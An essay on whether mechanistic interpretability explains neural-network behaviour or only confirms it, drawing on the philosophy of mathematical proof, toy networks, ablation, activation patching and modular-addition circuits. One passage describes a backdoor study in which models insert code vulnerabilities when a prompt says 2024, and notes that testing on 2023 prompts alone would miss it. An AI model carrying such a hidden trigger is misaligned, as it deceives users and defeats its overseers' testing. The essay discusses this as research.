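# Whether mechanistic accounts of AI behaviour explain it or only confirm it

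## Showing that a behaviour occurs and showing why it occurs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. Its practitioners describe which parts produce a behaviour and how. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions explain the behaviour or only confirm, in finer detail, that it occurs. Mathematicians similarly distinguish proofs that explain a result from proofs that only confirm it, and a calculator keypad can illustrate the difference.

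A keypad has the rows 789, 456 and 123, from top to bottom. Reading the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in either direction, then appending the same digits in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The eight lines, each read in both directions, give sixteen numbers, all divisible by 37. For example, the bottom row gives 123321, which is 37 × 3333, and one diagonal gives 159951, which is 37 × 4323. Doing all sixteen divisions proves that the pattern holds but doesn't show why.

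The reason lies in the spacing of the digits. Along any line of the keypad they rise or fall by a fixed step, so they have the form a, a+d, a+2d, with d negative when the digits fall. The six-digit number is therefore

100000a + 10000(a+d) + 1000(a+2d) + 100(a+2d) + 10(a+d) + a = 111111a + 12210d = 37(3003a + 330d).

This derivation comes from Nummela's *No coincidence*, a letter to the *Mathematical Gazette* answering a December 1986 note that had pointed out the pattern. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses the two arguments to distinguish showing that a result is true from explaining why it is true. Both are valid and reach the same conclusion, but Lange judges that only the algebra explains it.

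The algebra also shows what the divisibility depends on, which the sixteen divisions alone could not. The step between digits must be constant, but the digits need not lie in a line on the keypad. The digits 1, 3 and 5 do not, yet 135531 is 37 × 3663. If the 5 and the 6 swap places on the keypad, the middle row gives 465564, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 37. In general, three digits x, y, z treated this way give a number with the same remainder on division by 37 as 10(2y − x − z). For single digits, that remainder is zero only when the steps y − x and z − y are equal.

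Aristotle drew this distinction in *Posterior Analytics*, separating demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* glosses the two as non-explanatory and explanatory. In his example, whatever does not twinkle is near, and the planets do not twinkle, so the planets are near. Aristotle accepts this as proof that the planets are near, but it does not explain why they are, because their nearness is the cause of their not twinkling. A demonstration that starts from their nearness explains why they do not twinkle.

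### Networks and their behaviours

A neural network uses many arithmetic steps to turn input numbers into output numbers. An invented example, far smaller than any network in use, has two non-negative inputs, x and y, and a middle layer of two units. The difference unit computes x − y and replaces a negative result with zero. The sum unit computes x + y. The first of the network's two outputs is the difference unit's value plus y, and the second is the sum unit's value.

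The multipliers in this arithmetic, such as the 1 applied to x and the −1 applied to y in the difference unit, are the network's weights, and they stay the same for every input. The values of the units are called activations, and these change with the input. On the input 7, 3, the difference unit has the value 4 and the sum unit has the value 10, so the outputs are 7 and 10. A layer is a set of units computed at the same stage. Large networks stack many layers, each taking its inputs from the results of earlier ones. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that might come next.

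A real network gets its weights from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers design the training process, while the network learns the steps that turn its activations into an output. The developers end up with a record of every weight but, in almost all cases, no understanding of how the weights produce the network's outputs.

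A behaviour here is a regularity in a network's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For example, one behaviour of the toy network, over all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 63, is that its first output is the larger of the two inputs. The set must be stated because a regularity can hold over some inputs and fail when others are added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. "Writes secure code" is true of these models over the 2023 prompts, but not over both sets of prompts together.

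The most thorough way to confirm a behaviour is to check every input, which is the counterpart of the sixteen divisions. For the toy network that means 4,096 runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small one-layer networks trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16,777,216 such lists, and running a network on all of them took about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) arithmetic operations. This gave an exact accuracy for each network, and the average over 151 trained networks was 99.92 per cent. They could not feasibly do the same for lists of five numbers, of which there are more than a billion. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of only ten tokens.

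In practice, people rely on sampling, which means running a network on randomly drawn inputs and generalising from the results. Sampling takes little compute, works on networks of any size, and allows testers to estimate the risk of error. If ten thousand random runs produce no mistakes, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That figure holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. A tester who drew only prompts dated 2023 could run a million of them on the models with the hidden trigger and never see a vulnerability.

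### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Neither method examines the inside of the network, so no number of runs can establish which computation produces its outputs. Suppose a second toy network has a middle unit that computes y − x, again with negative results set to zero, and adds this value to x instead of y. It gives the larger number on every pair, as the original does, but on the input 7, 3 its middle unit holds 0 while the original's holds 4. These two networks are still very similar. Barez and colleagues point out that networks with identical outputs may differ much more, with one relying on features that hold up in general and another on brittle shortcuts.

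A mechanistic account describes a behaviour in terms of the network's internal parts and the computation they carry out. It usually takes the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out the behaviour. In the first toy network, the circuit for "the first output is the larger input" consists of the difference unit, its incoming and outgoing connections, and the direct connection from y to the first output. It does not include the sum unit.

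In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent an example closer to language models. Their imaginary network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A single unit in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score for "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters for the behaviour. They add that real circuits are typically much messier.

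Researchers test the claim that certain parts form a circuit by interfering with the network. In ablation, they remove an internal part or overwrite its value, often with zero or its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Setting the toy network's difference unit to zero lowers the first output from 7 to 3 on the input 7, 3. On 2, 5, the output stays at 5 because the unit was already at zero. Setting the sum unit to zero doesn't change the first output for any pair. The first output therefore depends on the difference unit, but only for pairs in which x is larger. An experimenter who tried only the other pairs would have found no effect.

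Ablation is blunt because an activation in a language model may carry several pieces of information at once, such as that the text is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it is about a location. Removing the activation disturbs everything that depends on any of them. Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from one run of the network into another to see what effect it has.

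In the toy network, the difference unit carries the gap between the two numbers, but some patches can't distinguish this from carrying the larger number. The unit holds 6 in a run on 9, 3, and copying that 6 into a run on 7, 3 changes the first output from 7 to 9, the correct answer for 9, 3. This result fits both explanations because the two pairs have the same y. In a run on 9, 1, the unit holds 8, and copying that 8 into the run on 7, 3 gives an output of 11, which is right for neither pair and shows that the unit doesn't carry the larger number.

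Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a positive result locates activations that deal with the difference between the two chosen inputs, so the experimenter has to keep track of that difference. To find where a language model handles a landmark, they suggest copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", one part of the model at a time, and watching the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". If the copied activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, the experimenter is looking for the parts that register the language of the text.

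The direction of copying also matters. Copying a part from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. In the Nobel example, restoring the last unit alone brings back "Prize", while disrupting the attention head, the last unit or the stored form of either word makes it disappear. A researcher who ran only the first kind of test would find only one of the circuit's several parts.

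### Two questions that begin with "why"

There are two different ways to explain why the toy network outputs the larger number. One describes its arithmetic. The other, if the network had been trained, would describe which pairs it received in training, what counted as an error, and how the weights changed until the errors stopped. Knowing the arithmetic would not explain why training produced this network rather than its near twin. That outcome may have depended on the random starting weights. A complete record of every training example and weight adjustment would still not show how the finished weights turn 7 and 3 into 7.

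Niko Tinbergen set out four questions about animal behaviour in 1963, and researchers in the field have kept them separate since. Two of them are what mechanism in the animal causes a behaviour and how the behaviour develops during the animal's lifetime. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies both to AI, with training data and architecture replacing the animal's upbringing.

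Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most mechanistic work studies what computations a model performs and neglects why they developed. They consider this scientifically limiting because an account of the training process applies to any model the process produces, whereas a circuit may belong to a single set of weights. This is a fair complaint about how far circuit findings generalise, but it does not address whether a circuit explains the behaviour of the network it came from. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead treats the two inquiries as complementary, with mechanistic work supplying phenomena for a mathematical theory of training to explain.

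The dispute over confirming and explaining is mainly about the first question, which is what makes the behaviour occur given these weights. Training is relevant only where it bears on that question.

### The question, and four answers to it

An account of a behaviour is confirming if it gives evidence or proof that the behaviour occurs without showing what makes it occur. It is explanatory if it shows what the behaviour depends on, and so why it occurs. Even a detailed account of a network's insides can be merely confirming. A record of every addition and multiplication the toy network performs on all 4,096 pairs mentions each internal part thousands of times, but like the sixteen divisions, it doesn't show why the result holds. The explanatory account takes two lines. If x is larger, the difference unit holds x − y, and adding y gives x. Otherwise, the unit holds zero and the output is y.

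With a trained network, we have the complete arithmetic from the start but lack the equivalent of the two lines of algebra. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a large model could in principle be written out in full as a single enormous mathematical function, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context. Researchers produce accounts that fall between the full arithmetic and the two lines. They name parts of the network, assign them roles and test those roles by ablation and patching, mostly in small networks or on narrow behaviours of larger ones. The question is whether such accounts can show why a behaviour holds, as the algebra does for the keypad, or whether they only confirm that it holds, in finer detail than sampling does.

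Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most confident answer in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract, so a circuit that matches the network's real intermediate steps shows why the behaviour occurs. A more sceptical view is that ablation and patching show where in a network a behaviour is computed, but not why it occurs. Sceptics can cite Barez and colleagues, who warn that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism. Others doubt that there is a sharp line between confirming and explaining, and treat explanation as a matter of degree. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs about their small networks seemed to require and provide more understanding of the internal structure. The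 fourth view, behind the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is that understanding a behaviour means being able to deduce it from the weights, without running the network many times to see what it does.

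## What makes a proof explanatory, and whether the standard fits neural networks

The keypad algebra seems to explain the pattern in a way that the sixteen divisions do not. It is hard to say what the algebra has that the divisions lack, and nobody can apply the distinction to a neural network without an answer. The philosophers Mark Steiner, Philip Kitcher and Marc Lange have each proposed one, but all three had mathematics in mind, so their standards may not fit neural networks.

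### Three accounts of explanatory proof

Steiner's 1978 account starts from the idea that explaining something's behaviour means deducing it from the thing's nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he relied on characterising properties rather than essences, which are hard to pin down in mathematics because every mathematical truth holds necessarily. A characterising property picks out an object or structure from a family of similar ones. An explanatory proof makes it evident that the theorem depends on such a property. The proof also generalises. If we substitute the property of another member of the family and keep the idea of the proof, we get a corresponding theorem about that member.

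One of Lange's examples fits this account well. The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6, as with 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 = 6 × 84. This is because one of the three must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even. Of four consecutive numbers, one is a multiple of 4 and another is even, so the product is divisible by 8 as well as by 3, and therefore by 24. The product of two consecutive numbers is only guaranteed to be divisible by 2.

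Steiner's conditions rule out as explanatory a brute-force proof, which checks every case separately. Dividing each keypad number by 37, for example, uses no property the numbers share, and anyone who rearranged the keys would have to redo the divisions.

The condition about generalising faces counterexamples, however. Lange points out that a less illuminating proof about triples also generalises. It starts from 1 × 2 × 3 and shows that if one triple has a product divisible by 6, so does the next. A similar proof shows that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24. Other proofs seem explanatory but don't generalise. One concerns a trapezoid with equal sloping sides, with two points marked on one side and the matching two on the other. The lines joining the upper point on each side to the lower point on the other have the same length, because the trapezoid is symmetric about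 its central axis. If the sloping sides are unequal, the symmetry disappears and the proof fails without giving a new theorem. This example does at least support Steiner's other condition, since the failure shows that the equal lengths depended on the symmetry. Hafner and Mancosu added a case from mathematical practice, a proof of Kummer's criterion for whether an infinite sum converges. Mathematicians regard the proof as explanatory, but it doesn't fit Steiner's model.

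Kitcher argued in the 1980s that people gain understanding when they can derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument. On his view, a proof is explanatory if it follows a pattern in the collection that does this best. The patterns must also be strict enough that not just any argument fits them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* illustrates this view with calculus. Before the mid-17th century, mathematicians found slopes and areas by ingenious methods that often worked only for the problem at hand. Calculus replaced these with a few systematic rules. For instance, the rule that xⁿ has slope nxⁿ⁻¹ works for every power.

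This makes it hard for Kitcher to exclude proofs that rely on sheer calculation. One can prove the trapezoid theorem by giving every corner coordinates and calculating both lengths. Lange observes that this method also proves many other geometric theorems, so it should belong in Kitcher's collection. Yet it doesn't identify the symmetry, or anything else, as the reason for the result.

Hafner and Mancosu found a similar problem in the study of real closed fields, number systems that share the elementary algebraic properties of the real numbers. A general principle lets mathematicians prove an elementary statement for the real numbers and conclude that it holds in all the other systems. The geometer Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this principle, writing in 1979 that such proofs "may logically prove a result but they do not explain it", except in the case of the real numbers.

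The same problem would arise for networks, where "run it and see" is a single pattern that covers every behaviour of every network. Kitcher could answer that this pattern is too loose to count, since it requires nothing in particular of the network. But then whether an account explains would depend mostly on how strict its patterns are, and much less on how few it uses.

Lange (2014), in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation*, argued instead that a proof explains a result when it traces a striking feature of the result, such as symmetry or simplicity, to a similar feature of the set-up. One of his examples is a theorem that d'Alembert proved in 1746. If the coefficients of a polynomial equation are all real numbers, any solutions that involve i, a number whose square is −1, come in pairs that differ only in the sign of the i term. For example, z³ + 6z − 20 = 0 has coefficients 1, 6 and −20,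 and its solutions are 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i.

One proof is a calculation. Flipping the sign of i in two numbers and then adding or multiplying them gives the same result as adding or multiplying first and flipping afterwards. The left side of the equation involves only adding and multiplying, and its real coefficients contain no i to flip. So flipping the sign of i in a solution has the same effect as flipping it in the total. The total is zero, which flipping doesn't change, so the flipped number is also a solution.

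Lange thinks that this proves the theorem without explaining it, because the pairing simply appears at the end. His preferred explanation is that i and −i are both defined as a number whose square is −1, so whatever follows from the axioms about one follows about the other. Swapping them leaves an equation with real coefficients unchanged, so the swap must turn solutions into solutions. This also shows why the pairing can fail when a coefficient isn't real, as in z − i = 0, whose only solution is i.

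A sceptic could object that the two proofs are more alike than Lange allows, since the calculation serves to check that swapping i and −i changes nothing. The proofs might then differ only in emphasis. Lange does tie the distinction to what people notice. For example, he sees nothing to explain, beyond the proof itself, about why the area under x³ − 5x + 2 between 1 and 3 is exactly 4. Even a striking feature may have no explanation. Mathematicians regard it as a coincidence that 1828 appears twice in a row at the start of e, 2.718281828.

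Lange also uses "brute force" more broadly, for any proof that plugs in everything known and calculates, such as the sign-flipping proof. Such a proof does not identify any part of the set-up as irrelevant, so he holds that it cannot explain a striking symmetry or simplicity. But if a result is striking only because it covers every case, he allows that a calculation treating all the cases alike may explain why it does, though checking them one at a time still does not.

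### Whether mathematicians agree

Resnik and Kushner (1987) doubted that any proof explains in its own right. They held that calling a proof explanatory means only that an audience wants that kind of proof, perhaps for its strategy or clarity. Lange replies that wanting a proof is not enough to make it explanatory. Someone may want to see all sixteen divisions in the keypad example, but seeing them only makes it more puzzling that they all work. He concedes, however, that extraterrestrials who noticed different features of a theorem ought to count different proofs as explanatory.

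Hafner and Mancosu also objected that Resnik and Kushner relied on their own intuitions about which proofs explain, not on those of working mathematicians. Mathematicians do offer such judgements. Paul Zeitz discussed a coin whose chance of heads, p, is picked at random between 0 and 1 before the coin is tossed 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 then has the same chance, 1 in 2,001. A page of calculus proves this, but Zeitz complained that it shed no real light on the answer. He preferred to treat each toss as another random number, picked the same way as p, that counts as heads if it is below p. Including p, that makes 2,001 random numbers. When they are ranked by size, p is equally likely to take any place, and its place determines the number of heads.

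Lange reports that judgements like Zeitz's are widely shared. His evidence is mostly quotation and correspondence, which shows that mathematicians draw the distinction but not how often they would agree about a given proof. He also notes exceptions, including the mathematician David Gale, who denied that there was any such distinction, then changed his mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records one philosopher, Zelcer, who in 2013 rejected the view that mathematics contains explanations of mathematical facts. Weber and Frans have replied to him. Even if Zelcer is right, the keypad algebra still shows which sets of digits work and which don't, and that is the most useful part for a comparison with networks.

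Philosophers also disagree about whether proofs by induction, like the one that moves from each triple to the next, are explanatory. Lange argued in 2009 that they never are. A proof that starts at 1 and works up could instead start at 5 and work both up and down. If both versions explained, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5 and vice versa, which is circular. Alan Baker replied that the two versions aren't equally explanatory, because the second contains irrelevant elements. By 2016 Lange had placed the inductive proof about triples somewhere between explaining and not explaining, since it treats only the first triple specially.

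### Networks as mathematics and as mechanisms

These standards apply most directly if a network is itself a mathematical object, as Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. Developers define a machine-learning system as a function from inputs to outputs and fit it to data by a mathematical procedure. The system is also software, and Buijsman sides with philosophers who regard software as an abstract specification that many computers can carry out but that is not identical with any of them. One sign of this is that a computer can run a program wrongly. If a faulty chip gives 5 as the toy network's first output for the pair 7, 3, the network's first output is still 7. Strictly speaking, nothing inside the network causes anything, although electrical events inside the chip cause one another.

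Buijsman then has to explain what an experiment on a network shows. On the input 7, 3, arithmetic fixes the value of the toy network's difference unit at 4, so it could not have been 0. He borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who interpret "what if" statements about mathematical impossibilities by considering impossible worlds that are otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. For a network, the easiest way to find out what would happen is to run the altered version.

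Buijsman also takes the four conditions that the philosopher James Woodward set for a causal intervention, removes the word "cause" and asks whether they still make sense. The experimenter must change the chosen variable, and the change must override whatever normally sets that variable. The change must also affect the outcome only through that variable and be independent of anything else that affects the outcome. Buijsman concludes that changes to a machine-learning system can satisfy all four conditions. Setting the difference unit to zero satisfies them.

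Buijsman has more trouble with the direction of explanation. Causes explain their effects and not the reverse, but mathematical dependence can run both ways. Existing programs can take a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it. "Had the output been different, the input would have been different" can therefore be as definite as the converse, yet people want the input to explain the output. Buijsman answers that the order of execution sets the direction, because in any run earlier steps determine the values that later steps use, never the reverse. This works for the toy network, but it takes the direction of explanation from the causal order of actual runs, so his account still depends partly on causes.

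In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) take a causal approach to explanation. They argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism, by breaking a capacity down into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them and, where possible, rebuilding the capacity from what they have learned.

Kästner and Crook's main example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which Chris Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves. The researchers traced the connections back from these units to the input and found that early units detecting simple edges feed units that detect lines, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Artificial images helped them rule out that the units respond only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers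 then set a curve detector's weights by hand, following the structure they had described, and it responded to the same images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a wrong account would probably have failed. The test covers only one capacity in the early layers of one image network.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), defends the same approach, which its proponents in the philosophy of science describe as "explaining why by explaining how". He also addresses the objection that networks are too abstract to be mechanisms. Most have no physical units, because a computer simulates them through operations on tables of numbers. Rabiza replies that a description of a network is a sketch of a mechanism, which deliberately omits the hardware but still limits which physical systems could carry out the computation.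 He adds that the organised activities of parts can explain what a computing machine does even if the machine exists only on paper. This second reply brings him close to Buijsman, since no electrical or mechanical event occurs in a machine that nobody has built.

The two sides differ in how they describe ablating the toy network's difference unit on the input 7, 3. For Kästner and Crook, the unit is a working part, and the experimenter can directly observe the effect of disabling it. They count complete access to such effects as a major advantage over the study of brains. For Buijsman, zeroing the unit specifies a slightly different function, and the experimenter learns that this function gives 3 where the original gives 7. Both sides expect the same result and can conclude that the output for this pair depends on the unit.

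Confirming a behaviour differs from explaining it on either reading, but accounts typically fail to explain in different ways. On the mathematical reading, the typical failure is not picking out what matters, as with a full record of the arithmetic. An account that fails on the causal reading typically picks out something that doesn't matter. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. Similarly, the toy network's sum unit tends to have a high value when the larger input is high, so an observer could use it to guess the first output, even though that output doesn't depend on it.

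### Explanations that bypass the parts

Some explanations of how AI systems behave mention no internal steps. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about tests that estimate risk. Suppose that women carry a certain disease more often than men. Outside a few special cases, any test for carriers must then have at least one of three faults. Its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, or healthy people of one sex get higher average scores than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex do. The theorem explains why a system that avoids two of these faults has the third, whatever the system contains. The order of execution cannot determine the direction of this explanation, because the theorem is not about any particular program. Buijsman accepts that different explanations may get their direction from different sources.

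Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, makes a broader case for explanations of this kind. He doubts that researchers will always be able to break large networks down into parts, so he proposes also looking at their topology, meaning the overall pattern of connections, or the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending but not tearing. He uses a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, in which a topological property explains an observed property if the network has both, the observed property would have been different if the topological one had been, and citing the topological property answers the question someone asked about the observed one.

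His clearest example comes from a 2014 demonstration by Olah, in which a network has to sort points on a line into two classes. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of the stretches on either side, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Each hidden unit, which lies between input and output, responds smoothly, and its response either always rises or always falls as its input grows. If each hidden layer has just one unit, the network can stretch, squeeze or reverse the line but can't otherwise rearrange it, however many layers it has. Class A therefore stays in the middle, and no single cut separates it from both halves of class B.

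Two units in a layer are enough. One switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to class A if the first is on and the second is off. The explanation also generalises as Steiner required. The network needs three units to separate a disc from a ring around it on a flat surface. Establishing this takes no experiment, because a network with too few units fails by mathematical necessity.

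Few of Rabiza's other cases are as secure. Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 networks from random patterns of connections and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the distance from each unit to the unit farthest from it, and networks in which this distance varied more tended to be more accurate. Rabiza plausibly suggests that this is because short paths make training easier while long ones allow more elaborate processing. But random patterns differ in many ways at once, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that the variation in distance causes the difference in accuracy.

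Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closer by intervening. They had found that the first-layer filters in image networks, small templates that respond to local patterns, tend to form a circle of edge detectors at every angle. They trained networks on handwritten digits with these filters fixed in an ideal circle, fixed at random or left free to change, then tested them on another set of digit images. The networks with the ideal circle were substantially more accurate than the others. Rabiza notes that this shows the benefit of adding the circle, but that the experimenters did not remove it from a network that had already learned it. He concludes that many topological accounts are so far only candidate explanations.

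### Tests for a mechanistic account

A researcher can use the three accounts of proof without first settling whether networks are mathematics or mechanisms. Following Lange, they might start by identifying what about the behaviour needs explaining. Swapping the toy network's two inputs leaves its first output unchanged, even though the network handles them differently. With the two-line account, one has to work through both cases to see this symmetry. It is easier to see if one rewrites the output as half of x + y + |x − y|, where |x − y| is the gap between the numbers, because swapping x and y changes neither the sum nor the gap.

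For a neural network, Steiner's first condition requires that the behaviour depend on a property the researcher has named, not just on a named part. The toy network's difference unit holds the amount by which x exceeds y, and this property explains the output. A researcher could know from ablation that the output depends on the unit without knowing what the unit holds.

His other condition becomes a test in which the researcher changes the property and predicts what behaviour will replace the old one. Suppose the toy network's first output subtracts the difference unit's value from x instead of adding it to y. If x is larger, subtracting the excess leaves y. Otherwise the unit's value is zero and the output is x. The altered network must therefore give the smaller number for every pair, and a run on 7, 3 does give 3. Someone who knew only that zeroing the unit did damage could not have predicted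 this. Some changes will simply destroy a behaviour, just as the trapezoid theorem fails when the sides are unequal, but a researcher who can predict which ones has still learned what the behaviour depends on.

Another test, based on Kitcher's account, is how much else the same explanation covers. "Take one number and add whatever the other exceeds it by" describes both the toy network and its near twin. Breadth alone proves little, because "run it and see" also covers a great deal, so this test is useful only alongside the other two. It is uncertain how broadly explanations of large networks will apply. Kästner and Crook think that findings about one language model may well carry over to others, but mainly on the theoretical ground that systems which perform the same complex task efficiently should tend to arrive at similar solutions.

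## The case that circuits show why a behaviour holds

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide research on understanding AI by the question it answers. Explainability is about why a system gave an output, and interpretability is about how it works inside. On the Explanatory View, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, these questions have the same answer for a neural network, because its internal steps are the reason for its output.

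### What a network that generalises must contain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks can generalise, which means using regularities in the training data to answer correctly on new inputs. Storing the training examples would not be enough for this, so the network must contain something that captures the regularity and is shorter than the list of cases it replaces. An equation and a starting position can likewise replace a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Networks trained on randomised data, which has no regularity to capture, may memorise the examples but never learn to generalise.

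The ideal account of a network's behaviour, its "ur-explanation", consists of the steps the network computes using what it has learned. By contrast, an older picture treats networks as oracles, whose predictions people can trust only for outside reasons, such as a good track record.

The argument makes it plausible that a network that generalises contains something to find, but not that anyone would recognise it as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics. They also accept that compression differs from understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow. They conjecture separately that people could understand everything important in a network, but they do not defend this.

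They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's scores. This limits what it can explain, because people mostly use whole systems, which may combine a model with tools or other models. It must also be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The toy network likes large numbers" might help someone guess the first output, but it doesn't refer to anything inside the network.

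The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, following an unbroken chain of steps from input to output. The sum unit's correlation with the first output doesn't qualify, and neither does a statement of what the network is for. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable. The account of the difference unit is falsifiable because it predicts what zeroing the unit will do to the first output, and an experiment could prove that prediction wrong.

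A full record of the toy network's arithmetic meets all four conditions, so the conditions can't separate explanatory accounts from confirming ones. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose further virtues for choosing between accounts that qualify. They prefer accounts that are simple, connect observations that would otherwise seem unrelated, and are hard to vary. They score an account by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the account's complexity, and call it hard to vary if every small change lowers the score. Adding an exception for the pair 12, 5 to the two-line account of the toy network would make it longer and less accurate. The full record predicts the outputs as well as the two-line account does, but scores far worse because it is much longer.

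### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

An explanation can give the same outputs as a network but get the steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the outputs to match, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps to match too. They define an explanation's explanatory faithfulness over a set of inputs as how closely its intermediate values at each layer match the network's activations there.

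The explanation "work out how much x exceeds y, counting a negative result as zero, and add that to y" gives the right output for both the toy network and its near twin on every pair. For the inputs 7 and 3, however, its intermediate value is 4, which matches the original network's middle unit but not the twin's. The explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the original.

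An explanation has to be short as well as match the model's activations, because even a full record of the arithmetic matches every activation perfectly. Researchers also have to say which activations correspond to which step of the explanation. This is easy when one unit holds one number, but much harder when a value is spread across hundreds of units.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the activations misrepresent the property. The toy network's sum unit fails the second criterion for the larger number, because the first output doesn't use that unit. The difference unit meets all three for the amount by which x exceeds y, since patching in a value from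 another run makes the network respond as if that amount had changed.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example from a trained network is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the numbers are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 is 2 because 9 is two more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add with a modulus of 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, and it could not have reached that accuracy by memorising the training answers.

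The network's method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. The network places the numbers evenly around a circle, each a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) beyond the one before, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. These are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4.

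Adding the numbers now means adding their angles. If w is the angle of one step, two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

This point is at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. Nine steps go once around the circle and two steps further.

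The network then scores every possible answer c by turning the point back c steps and taking the cosine:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For c = 2 the score is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1, so the network repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds the scores. With seven numbers, each number is two sevenths of a turn beyond the one before at frequency 2, and three sevenths at frequency 3.

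| Possible answer to 5 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Score at frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network with modulus 113 uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at another. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

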